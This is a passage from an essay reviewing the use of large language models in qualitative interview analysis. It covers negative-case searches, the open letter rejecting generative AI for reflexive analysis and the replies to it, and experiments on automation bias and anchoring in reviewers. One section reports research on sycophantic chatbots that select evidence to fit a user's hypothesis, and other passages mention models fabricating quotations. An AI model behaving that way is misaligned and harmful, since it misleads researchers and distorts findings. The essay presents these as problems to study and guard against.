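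*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026) presents a tool that stores each of the model's decisions with the passage behind it, so that researchers can check decisions one at a time. Comparing totals is a poor substitute, because equal totals can come from different transcripts. For one code, the total was 15 transcripts in both the model's analysis and the original codebook, but the model had 23 transcripts to work with and the original study had 30.

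To search for negative cases, the researcher has to make a claim that could be wrong. For example, a nurse who keeps a second record because the tablet is slow contradicts the claim that "nurses keep second records because they expect blame", whereas almost nothing a nurse says could contradict "nurses think about blame". In *Virtual Reality in Health Professions Education*, Yu, Rowe and Frantz (2026) report using ChatGPT for this search in a study of 18 university educators. After the lead researcher had finished the initial analysis, the team gave ChatGPT the codebook, anonymised transcripts and the research question, and asked for excerpts that contradicted the findings. They treated the results as unverified notes and checked them against the transcripts and recordings.

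Searching for contrary excerpts suited that study because the lead researcher openly wanted virtual reality used in health teaching, and someone with that hope could easily overlook complaints. However, the account of the method gives no count of contrary excerpts and mentions no theme that changed because of them. It shows how to run such a search but provides little evidence that the search helps.

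A search for contradictions can also produce false ones. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026) paired each of its questions with an opposing question about barriers. The retrieval step sometimes returned only loosely related passages, and the model treated them as relevant because it had no access to the rest of the data. A prompt should therefore allow "none" as an answer.

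A comparison between groups is fair only if the groups go through the same procedure. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) compared 16,029 interview messages with 122,191 quotations from Reddit, sorting both under themes that the team had chosen in advance. The Reddit data also had the labels "off-topic" and "others" (for ideas outside the themes), which the interviews lacked because they had followed a set protocol. If an unexpected remark in an interview had to go under an existing theme while the same remark on Reddit could go under "others", the labels would account for part of any difference between the two sources.

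Consistency checks look for drift, the gradual change in how a person uses a code. An analyst might code a remark as "protecting herself against blame" in March and a very similar one as "distrust of technology" in May. *Co-Refine* (2026) criticises standard qualitative software for leaving such checks to manual review at the end, when drift may already have affected the coded data, and proposes checks during coding. The analyst still has to judge each warning, since a code's meaning is supposed to develop in inductive work. She might decide that the later code fits better and recode the passages from March.

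### Time, coverage and blind spots

In a human-led analysis, researchers still do the reading, which is the slowest part of the work. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often spend weeks or months on coding, and that many respond by collecting smaller samples or studying narrower aspects of their data. At the rate given in *LLM-TA*, a little over three hours per transcript, one person would need about eight working weeks for 100 interviews. Checking the model's output takes additional time. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* describes a study in which a locally hosted model missed irony and fabricated quotations, so verifying its output increased the researchers' workload.

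A researcher who wants to cover more data can code only part of it by hand, as Prechelt did. The themes are then based only on that part. If the interviews left to the model contain something different, it may sort that material under the existing codes or leave it uncoded, and the researcher may never find out. The Reddit comparison is an extreme case. It started from 5.5 million entries, far more than a team could read, so people still chose the broad themes, but they did so by discussing the topic, largely without the data.

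A single analyst also brings only one set of expectations. Ververs and colleagues found their first three families immediately because they firmly expected respondents to talk about conditions, means and goals. Another reader might have started from the respondents' worries about their profession. Searching for negative cases can correct a theme, but it won't reveal one that nobody thought of. To look for missed themes, the researcher can write her own list and then ask the model for one. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, the human analysis emphasised dynamics between people, while the model's concentrated on structures and processes. The two lists may well differ, but comparing them won't reveal a theme that is missing from both.

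Asking the model only for supporting evidence is a mistake that is easier to avoid. Suppose the nurses made 30 remarks about lost data, 10 of them about blame. If the analyst asks for remarks about blame, the model returns 10 good quotations and leaves out the other 20 remarks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes this effect mathematically for chatbots that go along with their users. Such a chatbot draws its examples from what the user's hypothesis predicts, p(d | h\*), rather than from what the world produces, p(d | true process). Even a rational user is then likely to grow more confident in a wrong hypothesis. Checking the quotations doesn't reveal the problem, because they can all be genuine.

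*Planetary health education in practice* comes close to this mistake. Its primary author developed themes first, then used a model to "corroborate emergent categories" and to check their consistency across events. Asking a model to corroborate categories is likely to produce agreement, and a researcher who stops there may settle on her interpretation too early. Also asking the model for evidence against the categories takes very little effort.

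### What researchers want help with, and what they want to keep

A researcher who codes everything herself and has a model check the result still does most of the interpretation, but many researchers dislike this arrangement. Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, asked 16 researchers to rank three arrangements. Seven ranked coding without AI first, five chose AI coding reviewed by a person, and four chose human coding reviewed by AI. Seven ranked human coding reviewed by AI last, more than ranked either of the others last.

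Some participants objected to the extra work of rechecking the AI's checks. Others objected to the AI's role. "I do not want the AI to check my work", one said, and another compared it to having her competence doubted by something born yesterday. But those who liked the arrangement also gave ownership as a reason. One doctoral student said that going through the data first made her feel she owned more of the results. The participants agreed that ownership mattered, but some located it in the first reading and others in the final decision. Puranik and colleagues warn that AI suggestions could turn ownership into approving interpretations instead of authoring them.

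The ranking is weak evidence about current models. The participants had two minutes to read short descriptions of the arrangements, just after trying a prototype that generated themes with an older, non-LLM technique. Puranik and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored their views. The word "review" may also have affected the ranking. In Buckland's protocol, the model also comes in after the human work, but the researcher chooses what to ask it. One participant already used ChatGPT like this, as an extra check when she had no collaborator. All five participants from industry wanted some AI involvement, and one who worked with data from several countries valued it for confirming themes and reducing human error.

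The participants were generally willing to delegate repetitive work such as scanning large datasets, but reluctant to delegate ambiguous coding decisions. The four researchers in Ngo and colleagues' study similarly accepted the model's help in extracting excerpts but distrusted its labels. One of Puranik and colleagues' participants wished for a tool to "pull out quotes I'm looking for without me rereading everything". Current models can do much of this, but she would need to reread the data to discover which quotations the tool had missed.

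## The argument for leaving interpretation to people, and the replies

Many researchers want to keep the interpretive work because it makes the results feel like their own. Others argue that people ought to keep it, whatever they prefer. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) made this case in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Two of the letter's five authors, Braun and Clarke, devised reflexive thematic analysis, and the lead author, Tanisha Jowsey, also ran the Copilot test with colleagues.

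The signatories consider generative AI inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding. Their reasons are that AI cannot make meaning, that qualitative research is work for people, and that the technology harms workers and the environment.

### The letter's case, step by step

The first ground amounts to this argument:

1. Reflexive analysis consists of making meaning from what people say.
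2. Generative AI predicts text from statistical patterns and cannot make meaning.
3. Therefore generative AI has no proper place in any phase of reflexive analysis.

The second ground concerns the researcher. It relies on what Braun and Clarke call methodological congruence, the principle that the parts of a study should fit together:

1. Reflexive analysis requires a subjective, positioned and reflexive researcher.
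2. Everything used in a study should fit the kind of research it is.
3. Generative AI is not such a researcher.
4. Therefore using it in reflexive analysis is not congruent with the method.

Neither conclusion follows without a further premise, that anyone who uses a model hands over some of the interpretation. A pencil also cannot make meaning and is not a reflexive researcher, but reflexive analysts use pencils. A researcher who asks a model for themes clearly hands over some interpretation. One who has already written her theme about blame, and asks only for passages that contradict it, hands over much less. The signatories could reply that even this search takes judgement, because the model, unlike a word search, has to classify remarks as being about blame or not. That seems right, but it supports caution in proportion to how much the researcher delegates, and the signatories don't distinguish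 between degrees of delegation.

Several replies focus on this gap. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, compare generative AI to the software that qualitative researchers have long used to store and retrieve coded passages. They think generative AI can legitimately support reflexive work when researchers control it closely. The comparison is imperfect, since the older software mostly retrieves what a person has already coded. They also warn that total rejection could isolate qualitative research from wider developments, but the letter's argument could be sound even if following it had that effect. In a more precise reply, Greenhalgh endorses the worries about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but denies that they justify rejecting every use, because AI-led analysis and human-led practices differ in who holds epistemic authority.

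*Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also opposes a categorical ban. De Paoli, who has argued against such a ban, fears that prohibiting AI on metaphysical grounds would turn a discussion of method into dogma. That complaint would be fair if the ban covered all qualitative uses of AI, but it is less fair if the signatories are only saying what counts as reflexive analysis. Braun and Clarke can hardly be called dogmatic for describing the method they devised, and researchers who want to work differently can give their method another name.

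The letter's recommendation is narrower than one of the grounds for it. De Paoli points to the letter's statement that "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice", which is not limited to reflexive work. However, the rejection itself concerns reflexive approaches, and the signatories accept that software can automate word-counting forms of content analysis. A team that applies a fixed codebook and measures agreement could therefore use a model without going against the recommendation, though it would still have to consider the third ground.

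That ground includes the energy that AI consumes and the people who filter toxic content for its developers. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, quotes Jowsey et al. as acknowledging that this objection is more ethical than methodological. They still call the three grounds "interconnected". The connection makes sense if the first two grounds are right, because a technology that can contribute nothing to an analysis isn't worth any harm. If it can contribute something, researchers have to weigh the harm against the benefit.

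The harms don't depend on who interprets the interviews. A model uses electricity whether it is writing themes or finding quotations, so this objection also applies to human-led analysis that uses a model, though a pipeline that processes every transcript several times will use more electricity than a few searches. The objection also depends on facts that could change, such as how companies pay their workers and power their data centres. Greenhalgh recommends addressing these risks through governance.

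### "The model does not understand"

People often give four separate arguments for leaving interpretation to people: the model doesn't understand the interviews, it has no position of its own to reflect on, it wasn't present at the interviews, and it can't be held accountable for the result. The arguments have different consequences for what a researcher may delegate.

On understanding, the signatories call generative AI "simulated intelligence". In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, Nguyen and Welch (2026) call interpreting meaning "an inherently human capability". In a passage that De Paoli quotes, they say the limits of current tools come from how they generate text, and that neither better prompts nor larger models can remove those limits.

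De Paoli thinks we should stop asking whether a machine can perform qualitative analysis and ask instead whether a system can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. This resembles Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. When a colleague told De Paoli that LLMs would never grasp irony, he replied that plenty of people he knew didn't grasp it. He also points out that we cannot inspect other people's understanding any more than a machine's.

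The objection from understanding contains two claims, and De Paoli's reply works against only the first, which is a prediction that something that doesn't understand interviews will interpret them badly. We can test that, and the answer may change from one model to the next. The claim that models can't go beyond surface meaning is already too strong, since a model can return "protecting herself against blame" for the nurse who never mentions blame. De Paoli is also right that the failure of one chatbot is far from enough to show what no future model could do.

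The other claim is that text from a system that understands nothing isn't an interpretation, however apt it is. No test of a model's output could refute this. One reader made the same point in the comments on a reply to the letter in *Times Higher Education*, observing that the argument seemed conceptual rather than empirical. Even if the claim is true, its consequences are modest. A researcher who reads "accountability anxiety" in a model's output, goes back to the transcripts and thinks about what the nurses feared is making meaning, whether or not the model was. The claim rules out presenting a model's unreviewed themes as an interpretation, but not LLM-led analysis with a serious human reviewer, or any human-led use.

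De Paoli's proposal has its own problem because it would test the model together with the researcher who prompts it. If they do well, a signatory can say that the researcher supplied the understanding. Finding out what the model contributed would require varying how much the researcher does. De Paoli also doesn't define "close enough", and his rerun of the Copilot test had no independent judge.

Deborah Lupton, a co-author of the letter, has responded to the critics, but not on these points. According to De Paoli, she answered comments about the letter in an online post with the rhetorical question "AI Worship: the new Religion". He accepts that some people treat LLMs as oracles, but says this doesn't describe researchers who run experiments on them.

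### "It has no position to be reflexive about"

A reflexive researcher who used to be a nurse may recognise the fear of blame quickly, but she would also ask whether she expects it too readily. A language model has had no career or colleagues, so it seems to have nothing to examine.

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, dispute half of this, arguing that a model does have a position, which builds up in layers. Its developers choose the training text, and paid raters reward some answers over others. A company then adds standing instructions, which it usually keeps secret, and the user's prompts add another layer. Each layer can shift the output in ways nobody intended. For example, a filter meant to remove harmful material from one widely used collection of training text also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. A model trained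 on that collection might misread some participants more often than others, and its fluent output would not reveal the errors.

Still, Murray-Rust and colleagues don't think a model can own its position as a person can, because it has "only read" and can't be held to account for what it produces. This gives the reflexivity argument a better premise, which is that an LLM-led analysis has a perspective, but it belongs to no one who can examine it, and the researcher can discover only parts of it.

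Ahluwalia, Wilde and colleagues (2026), in *From bullshit to friction*, think a model could not examine itself if a researcher asked it to. They regard models' explanations of their own output as unfaithful, meaning the explanations don't reliably reflect what produced the output. They also apply the term "bullshit" in its philosophical sense of talk produced with indifference to the truth. They conclude that nobody can show that a model is doing the internal work that reflexivity requires.

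Even so, Ahluwalia and colleagues suggest using an LLM as a devil's advocate in reflexive work, because its unfamiliar way of reading may lead researchers to question their own assumptions. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, makes a similar reply to the letter, arguing that AI can provoke reflexivity without having it. His best example is a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions. The human analysts had dismissed one child's personal anecdote, but the model counted it as evidence for an argument, so they had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning.

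Goh runs AILYZE, a company that sells AI for qualitative research, so he has an interest in the answer. He also cites 96% agreement between the model and expert analysts in the same study, but that figure is of little use here because agreement is a standard from the coding reliability tradition. A commenter complained that he had misunderstood reflexive analysis. His account of the disagreement is better evidence than the percentage. The disagreement was useful because the analysts had a judgement of their own to reconsider, a point Goh doesn't discuss. Had they started from the model's codes, they might have accepted that the anecdote was evidence and never noticed that their definition was in doubt.

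In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026) extend reflexivity to the use of AI tools, which they call technological reflexivity. A researcher documents her prompts, looks critically for bias in the model, protects participants' data and keeps control of the interpretation. She also uses holdout validation, setting some data aside while she develops her procedure and then checking the procedure on it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models can help with alternative readings and negative cases. They also object to treating "generative AI" as one method, since many models are open and can run on a researcher's own computer.

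This is a good answer to the charge that anyone who uses a model has stopped being reflexive. But it doesn't make the model reflexive, and the researcher can only examine what she can detect. She can detect more by running the same task on several models and comparing the codebooks, which differed noticeably among the eight models that Tamme and colleagues tried. This comparison won't expose an assumption that all the models share.

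For reflexive research, the argument rules out replacing the researcher's perspective with the model's, however well the model performs. She can still use the model for limited tasks, as long as she considers how it may have affected them. The argument has much less force in a coding reliability study, which aims to reduce the influence of any one coder's perspective. Bias in the model would be a problem there because it would lead to wrong codes, and a team can measure those errors.

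### "It was not in the room"

Most transcripts leave out details that the interviewer may remember, such as that the nurse laughed before saying "it's me they'll ask", or that she lowered her voice when a manager walked past. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) argues that putting a generative model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions in which sound knowledge can emerge.

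But requiring the analyst to have been present at the interview would also rule out much human research. Second coders often work only from transcripts, as do researchers who reanalyse archived interviews. The Copilot test compared the chatbot's work with published analyses of datasets that other researchers had deposited. Interviewers can also record some of what they notice in field notes, which a model can process along with the transcript.

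The argument is more convincing as advice that researchers who were present at the interviews should use what they learned there. A researcher who conducted twenty interviews knows things that she hasn't written down, and some of them will occur to her only as she rereads the transcripts. If she uploads them to an LLM and reviews the five themes it returns, she may never draw on that knowledge. This is a reason to avoid LLM-led analysis when the interviewer is available to interpret. It gives little reason to avoid using an LLM to search for passages after she has interpreted the transcripts, or to analyze an archive, where neither the model nor the analyst met the participants.

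In Anthropic's study of 80,508 people, a model conducted the interviews as well as analyzing them. No researcher was present, so having people write the themes could not have put researchers in contact with participants. Someone who values a researcher's presence should object to the interview design before the analysis.

Goh is also concerned about people's voices, but he argues that a ban would leave many people's experiences unexamined. According to the researchers he quotes, analysing the 371 classroom transcripts without AI would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year. Few teams can afford that, particularly those with little funding. This is a real drawback of the letter's position. But a team that cannot read 371 transcripts could read 40 of them well, and it isn't obvious that a model's summary would better represent the children in the other 331. The better choice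 depends on whether the study needs breadth and on how accurately the model interprets what the children said.

Goh also has a theory about the signatories' motives. He says that qualitative researchers fought for recognition in fields that valued counting, that slow manual reading became part of their identity, and that AI looks to them like the old threat. He may be right about some of them, but people can have personal reasons for a view and still be correct. Lupton's remark about worship, which comes from the other side of the debate, has the same weakness.

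### Trust, opacity and the cost of checking

Nguyen and Welch also warn that enthusiasts place unwarranted trust in LLMs as neutral or objective research instruments and expect better prompts to fix whatever goes wrong. They attribute the resulting risks to uncritical adoption, so their warning applies to any careless use, and most directly to LLM-led analysis with little review.

De Paoli replies that his critics have misunderstood his and others' work, since he studies how a researcher and a model behave together and doesn't treat the model as a neutral instrument. That may be a fair defence of his own work, but it doesn't address the concern about researchers who use a model to get themes quickly. Liu and colleagues, who built their codebook from a model's labels, took the warning seriously and treated the model's contributions as something to inspect rather than trust.

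Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, base their argument on the opacity of LLMs. Companies keep their training data and many settings secret, and models change quickly, so a researcher can't fully describe her main instrument. Even if she could, nobody could readily explain why the model produced one code and not another. Many researchers also fail to report what they do know, such as the model, the settings and the prompts.

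Couto Teixeira and colleagues do not require interpretive research to be reproducible. They judge it by dependability (roughly, whether others can follow the process) and confirmability (whether the findings come from the data). They think generative AI in its current opaque form can meet neither standard.

De Paoli answers that people trust many things whose workings they don't know, such as aeroplanes. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because passengers rely on inspections, a long safety record and the fact that a crash is hard to miss, while a poor theme can go unnoticed for years. A better reply would be that readers can't see how a human analyst thinks either, and judge her work by the evidence she gives. If a model finds a passage and the researcher confirms that it supports her claim, readers don't need to know how the model found it.

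Relevant passages that the LLM missed are harder to deal with. Couto Teixeira and colleagues observe that checking output means looking for these false negatives as well as false positives. A thorough check for omissions requires reading all the data, which is much of the work the researcher hoped to avoid. They argue that this removes most of the promised saving in time. Since research ethics requires benefits to outweigh risks, and saving time is the main benefit, they doubt that researchers should use generative AI at all.

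That conclusion goes too far. In a human-led analysis, the researcher has already read the interviews, so she has some idea of what the model should find. How much work checking takes also depends on the task and on how often the model makes mistakes. Better documentation would solve part of the problem, and an open model on the researcher's own computer would at least stay the same from one week to the next. But she usually still can't explain why the model left something out. This is a minor weakness when the model is only searching for extra examples, but a serious one if it decided which themes exist.

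### "It cannot answer for the conclusion"

Suppose the hospital publishes the finding that its nurses expect to take the blame for lost data. A manager disputes it, and a nurse says that isn't what she meant. Somebody has to defend the claim or withdraw it. The argument from accountability goes like this:

1. Whoever publishes an interpretation of what people said owes reasons to those people and to readers.
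2. A model cannot owe anyone reasons or bear the consequences of being wrong.
3. Therefore a person must answer for the interpretation.
4. A person can answer for an interpretation only if she formed it herself.
5. Therefore a person must form the interpretation.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe models as producing assertions that no one asserts, while users often give these assertions more credit than they deserve. A person who takes a position exposes herself to challenge. A model can generate an apology and a new theme, but it has no reputation to lose and no obligation to the nurse.

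Accountability doesn't guarantee good work. De Paoli notes that the Copilot test found fabricated quotations in some of the published human analyses too. But readers can ask the researchers who wrote those papers for an explanation, and a journal can correct or retract the work. If a model fabricates a quotation, the researcher who published it is answerable in the same way.

Step four is the weak one, because people regularly answer for conclusions that someone else reached first. A judge may adopt reasoning that a clerk drafted, and a professor may sign a paper whose main idea came from a student. They can answer for these conclusions if they have examined the reasoning well enough to defend it. The researcher with five themes from a model can therefore become accountable for "accountability anxiety", but signing the paper isn't enough. She would have to compare that theme with distrust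 of technology, look for nurses who fit neither, and be prepared to drop the theme.

Liu and colleagues come close to this standard in an analysis that started from the model's labels. The researchers discussed every definition in their final codebook, wrote memos about it and agreed on it. They argue that this keeps the "interpretive chain of custody" intact, so they can report how each category reached its final form. But because the chain begins with the model's labels, it doesn't show why some labels never appeared.

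Accountability therefore excludes any analysis that nobody has examined closely enough to defend, but it allows some uses of models, including some LLM-led analysis. Auto-TA, a system that runs "without human review", fails this test if someone publishes its themes as findings without further work. A human-led analysis can also fail if the researcher relies on a search for contrary passages and can't say how thorough the search was.

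### If models interpreted as well as people

Suppose a model produces themes from the tablet interviews, and experienced analysts who don't know the source rate them as highly as their colleagues' work. That would refute the prediction that a system without understanding must interpret badly. The argument from accountability would still hold, because skill doesn't give a model obligations and a person would still have to answer for the published claim. But that argument might require less of the researcher.

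Taking responsibility for an analysis might not require working through every theme. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature can't explain every part of the thermometer, but she answers for choosing a reliable one and using it properly. If a model had a long record of good interpretations, a researcher might similarly answer for choosing it, for the interviews she gave it and for the checks she made.

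A technician, however, can check a thermometer against a known temperature. Researchers usually check an interpretation against another interpretation, so a model's good record would mostly mean that experts had approved of its themes. A more practical check is sometimes possible. If the hospital changes how it handles lost data and the nurses stop keeping second records, that is some evidence for the theme about blame, whoever proposed it. For a hospital that needs to decide what to fix, comparable output with sound quotations could well be enough.

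De Paoli's test may not be enough when the analyst's reasoning is part of the result. "Reasoning" could mean the justification for an interpretation, including the supporting passages, the rival readings and the grounds for preferring one. Readers can assess a justification without knowing who wrote it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing who found it, so a good justification should count even if a model wrote it. A proper version of the test would examine the justification too. Turing's judge could ask questions, so a judge of qualitative analysis should be able to ask why the theme is blame and not distrust, and then check the answer against the interviews.

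"Reasoning" could also mean how the analyst reached her view. Perhaps she first heard the interviews as complaints about poor training, then realised that she had been siding with the managers who commissioned the study, and went back to the transcripts. That history helps readers understand the theme and judge how far to trust it, and a model's log of merged codes can't replace it.

Reflexive thematic analysis treats this history as part of the finding. A model's themes would therefore not be an equivalent result, even if they were as good as a researcher's. The signatories are right to exclude LLM-led analysis from the method, even if they are wrong about what models can do with meaning. But this doesn't justify excluding models from every phase. A researcher who writes her theme first, asks a model for contrary passages and changes her mind after reading them still has a history to report,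 including the search.

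## Automation bias when people review a model's codes

A researcher who starts from a model's themes can still take responsibility for them if she examines them well enough to defend them. This can be hard, because reading the model's suggestions can change how she judges them.

Suppose a model labels the nurse's remark "it's me they'll ask, not the tablet" as "accountability anxiety". The reviewer reads the label before she has thought of one herself, and it fits well enough. She can accept it with one click, but to reject it she has to work out what is wrong, find a better label and perhaps recheck similar passages. Over several hundred passages, the extra effort adds up. A second reviewer then goes through the same suggestions and also accepts most of them. The team takes the reviewers' agreement as a sign that the codes are sound, although both reviewers saw the model's labels first.

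Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people checked carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had the extra work of correcting the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. The researchers could tell when someone had accepted an error because the task had right answers, which is much harder to do in qualitative coding.

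### Automation bias, anchoring and good suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing it against one's own judgement. Anchoring is the tendency to let the first answer one sees, whether from a machine or a person, influence later judgement. A reviewer with automation bias may barely read the nurse's remark, while an anchored reviewer may read it closely and still choose a code close to "accountability anxiety" because she saw that code first.

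A reviewer may also accept a label because she has compared it with the passage and found it right. This justified reliance looks the same in the finished dataset as the other two, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove bias. To tell the three apart, researchers can plant wrong suggestions and count how many reviewers accept, or tell reviewers that the same suggestions came from a colleague and see whether they follow them more or less often.

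Researchers can also ask someone to judge the labels without knowing whether a human or a model assigned them. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert who compared human and LLM coding this way preferred the human version 51.5% of the time and the LLM version 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For some codes, human coders agreed with one another but the expert preferred the model's interpretation. A reviewer who accepted many of the model's suggestions for those codes might have been right to do so.

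### What 410 annotators did with a model's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators recruited online. Their main dataset came from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about Covid-19 and vaccine decisions. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels for it, such as "Family & Friends" for people who mentioned relatives or friends as a factor in a health decision. Five annotators labelled each of 200 passages, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

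One group worked without suggestions. A second saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4 under each passage, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the list without the note using suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, and tried GPT-4's list on a second dataset of conversations held in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election.

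They measured overlap, the share of the model's labels that the annotators also applied. The table gives the New York results under the three-vote rule and two stricter ones.

| Votes needed for a label to count | Overlap with GPT-4, no suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4, suggestions shown | Overlap with Llama 3.1, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
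| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

How the suggestions appeared made fairly little difference under the three-vote rule, although highlighting produced the most unanimous labels. The suggestions influenced annotators about as much whether or not they were told that the labels came from AI. Anchoring may therefore explain the result better than any special trust in machines, though online workers who weren't told may well have guessed the source.

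GPT-4's suggestions didn't save annotators time, contrary to what Schroeder and colleagues had predicted. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per passage without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time. Still, the times don't indicate that people were clicking through without reading.

The assisted New York groups felt more confident in their answers than the unassisted group and thought they understood the task and the community better, but they failed checks of basic understanding about as often (11.6% of checks were failed across all conditions). The checks were easy because Schroeder and colleagues had chosen passages on which at least 13 of 15 earlier annotators agreed. Passing them could show that people were still paying attention, but not that they were still forming their own view of ambiguous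 passages.

Some of the extra agreement was probably justified. Without suggestions, annotators showed only low to moderate agreement with one another, and someone choosing from 20 labels can overlook one that fits. But some suggestions were poor. A screenshot of the task shows a speaker praising a place called Phipps: "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." The suggested label is "Employers", which the codebook reserves for people who mention work as a factor in a health decision. The speaker mentions no such decision, but an annotator who sees "jobs" next to "Employers" could easily accept the label.

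### How four mentions became nineteen

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The codebook had three labels for people's own motives in health decisions: not wanting to get the virus, getting back to normal, and basing decisions on data. Without suggestions, annotators applied the label about data to 4 of the 200 passages, which made it the rarest of the three. With GPT-4's suggestions, they applied it to 19, the same number as "getting back to normal".

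The speakers' words were the same for both counts, and the only difference was whether the annotators had seen suggestions. Yet a health department that saw the first count might focus on people's fear of infection and their wish to see friends again, while one that saw the second might put money into publishing vaccine studies.

Four may not be the correct number either, because the unassisted annotators may have missed people who mentioned evidence in passing. To find out, someone would have to reread the disputed passages and decide what "basing decisions on data" should include, such as whether it covers a person who only says she looked things up. If nobody has settled this, annotators may adopt the model's answer without noticing that the definition was unclear.

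A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem, because errors that all favour one label don't cancel out in a total as random errors partly do. If the same pattern held in 2,000 passages, the counts would be 40 and 190, and both would look more precise. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which the errors left after people reviewed machine labels were more systematic than the errors of people working alone.

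### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Researchers often use human-reviewed labels as the reference standard for testing a model. A common score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that match the reference, and recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model applies the code "blame" to 10 passages, the code appears on 20 passages in the reference, and 8 passages have the code in both. Precision is 8/10 = 0.80, recall is 8/20 = 0.40, and F1 is about 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match.

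GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against those of unassisted annotators, but the same labels had an average of 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. On the label for trust and relationships with community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. On discussion of a post-pandemic future, where GPT-4 already agreed well with unassisted annotators, its score stayed at 0.81.

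When a model proposes labels and people review them, counting the accepted labels as evidence that the model was right is circular, because the score partly measures how persuasive the suggestions were. If reviewers accepted everything, any model would score a perfect 1, however bad its labels were.

Using a second model as the judge doesn't solve this problem. Llama had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above either model's score against labels from people who worked without assistance. The two models shared some interpretations that the annotators did not. In *TACT*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) cite Kohli's finding that nine leading models used as judges made such similar errors that they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

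Agreement between human coders also loses its value when both accept a model's suggestions without much thought. Suppose two people working alone would agree on 80% of passages, with 50% agreement expected by chance. Their kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Now suppose both accept the model's suggestions on the same half of the passages and code the other half as before. They agree on all of the first half and 80% of the second, or 90% overall. If chance agreement is still 50%, kappa rises to 0.80, the usual threshold for reliability, although neither coder has read anything more carefully.

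Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, not for agreement that arises because the coders worked from the same suggestions. Agreement between coders is evidence that they found something in the data only if they had no other reason to choose the same code.

*CoAIcoder* (Gao, Choo and colleagues, 2023) trained 32 pairs of novices to code mock job interviews. The tool was a small classifier, not an LLM, and it learned from codes people had already entered. In one condition, the second coder received suggestions based on the first coder's work but believed they came from an AI. Before any discussion, these pairs had a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.16 for pairs without AI. When each person's tool learned only from that person's own codes, kappa stayed at 0.16, so the increase seems to have come from sharing a source rather than from having suggestions.

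The pairs with the shared source also finished this first phase faster, in 16 minutes instead of 19, but produced fewer distinct codes, on average 9.88 instead of 14.88. After each pair had discussed its codes and agreed on a codebook, the averages were 8 codes for pairs with the shared source and 6 for pairs without AI, not a significant difference. The experiment therefore shows early convergence but doesn't establish that the final codebooks were poorer. Some ideas may have disappeared before anyone could discuss them, but the pairs without AI also dropped many codes during discussion.

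### Do trained analysts resist suggestions?

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that online annotators may be especially easy to influence. Their annotators had no stake in the New York conversations and had not written the codebook. A researcher who has spent months on a project might be much more willing to reject a label.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had already studied this question with four policy experts, GPT-4 and eight interviews about AI policy in India. In the first stage, two experts developed topics from four of the interviews without GPT-4, while the other two received a list of 22 topics from it. The unaided pair produced 27 topics. The aided pair produced 12, mostly by grouping or removing GPT-4's topics, and added few of their own.

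The totals exaggerate the contrast between the unaided and aided pairs. Before they conferred, the unaided experts had 14 and 21 topics, and the aided experts had 14 and 12. The unaided pair then kept all their topics, while the aided pair merged many of theirs. GPT-4's omissions are more telling. Of the 20 topics that all four experts eventually agreed on, 5 had no equivalent in GPT-4's list. One was policing and surveillance, which experts defended adamantly although it took up only a small part of the interviews.

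In the second stage, each expert assigned the agreed topics to one interview without help and to another with GPT-4's assignments displayed. Average kappa with GPT-4 rose from 0.44 to 0.72. Average speed more than doubled, from 96 to 225 words per minute. The individual results varied a great deal:

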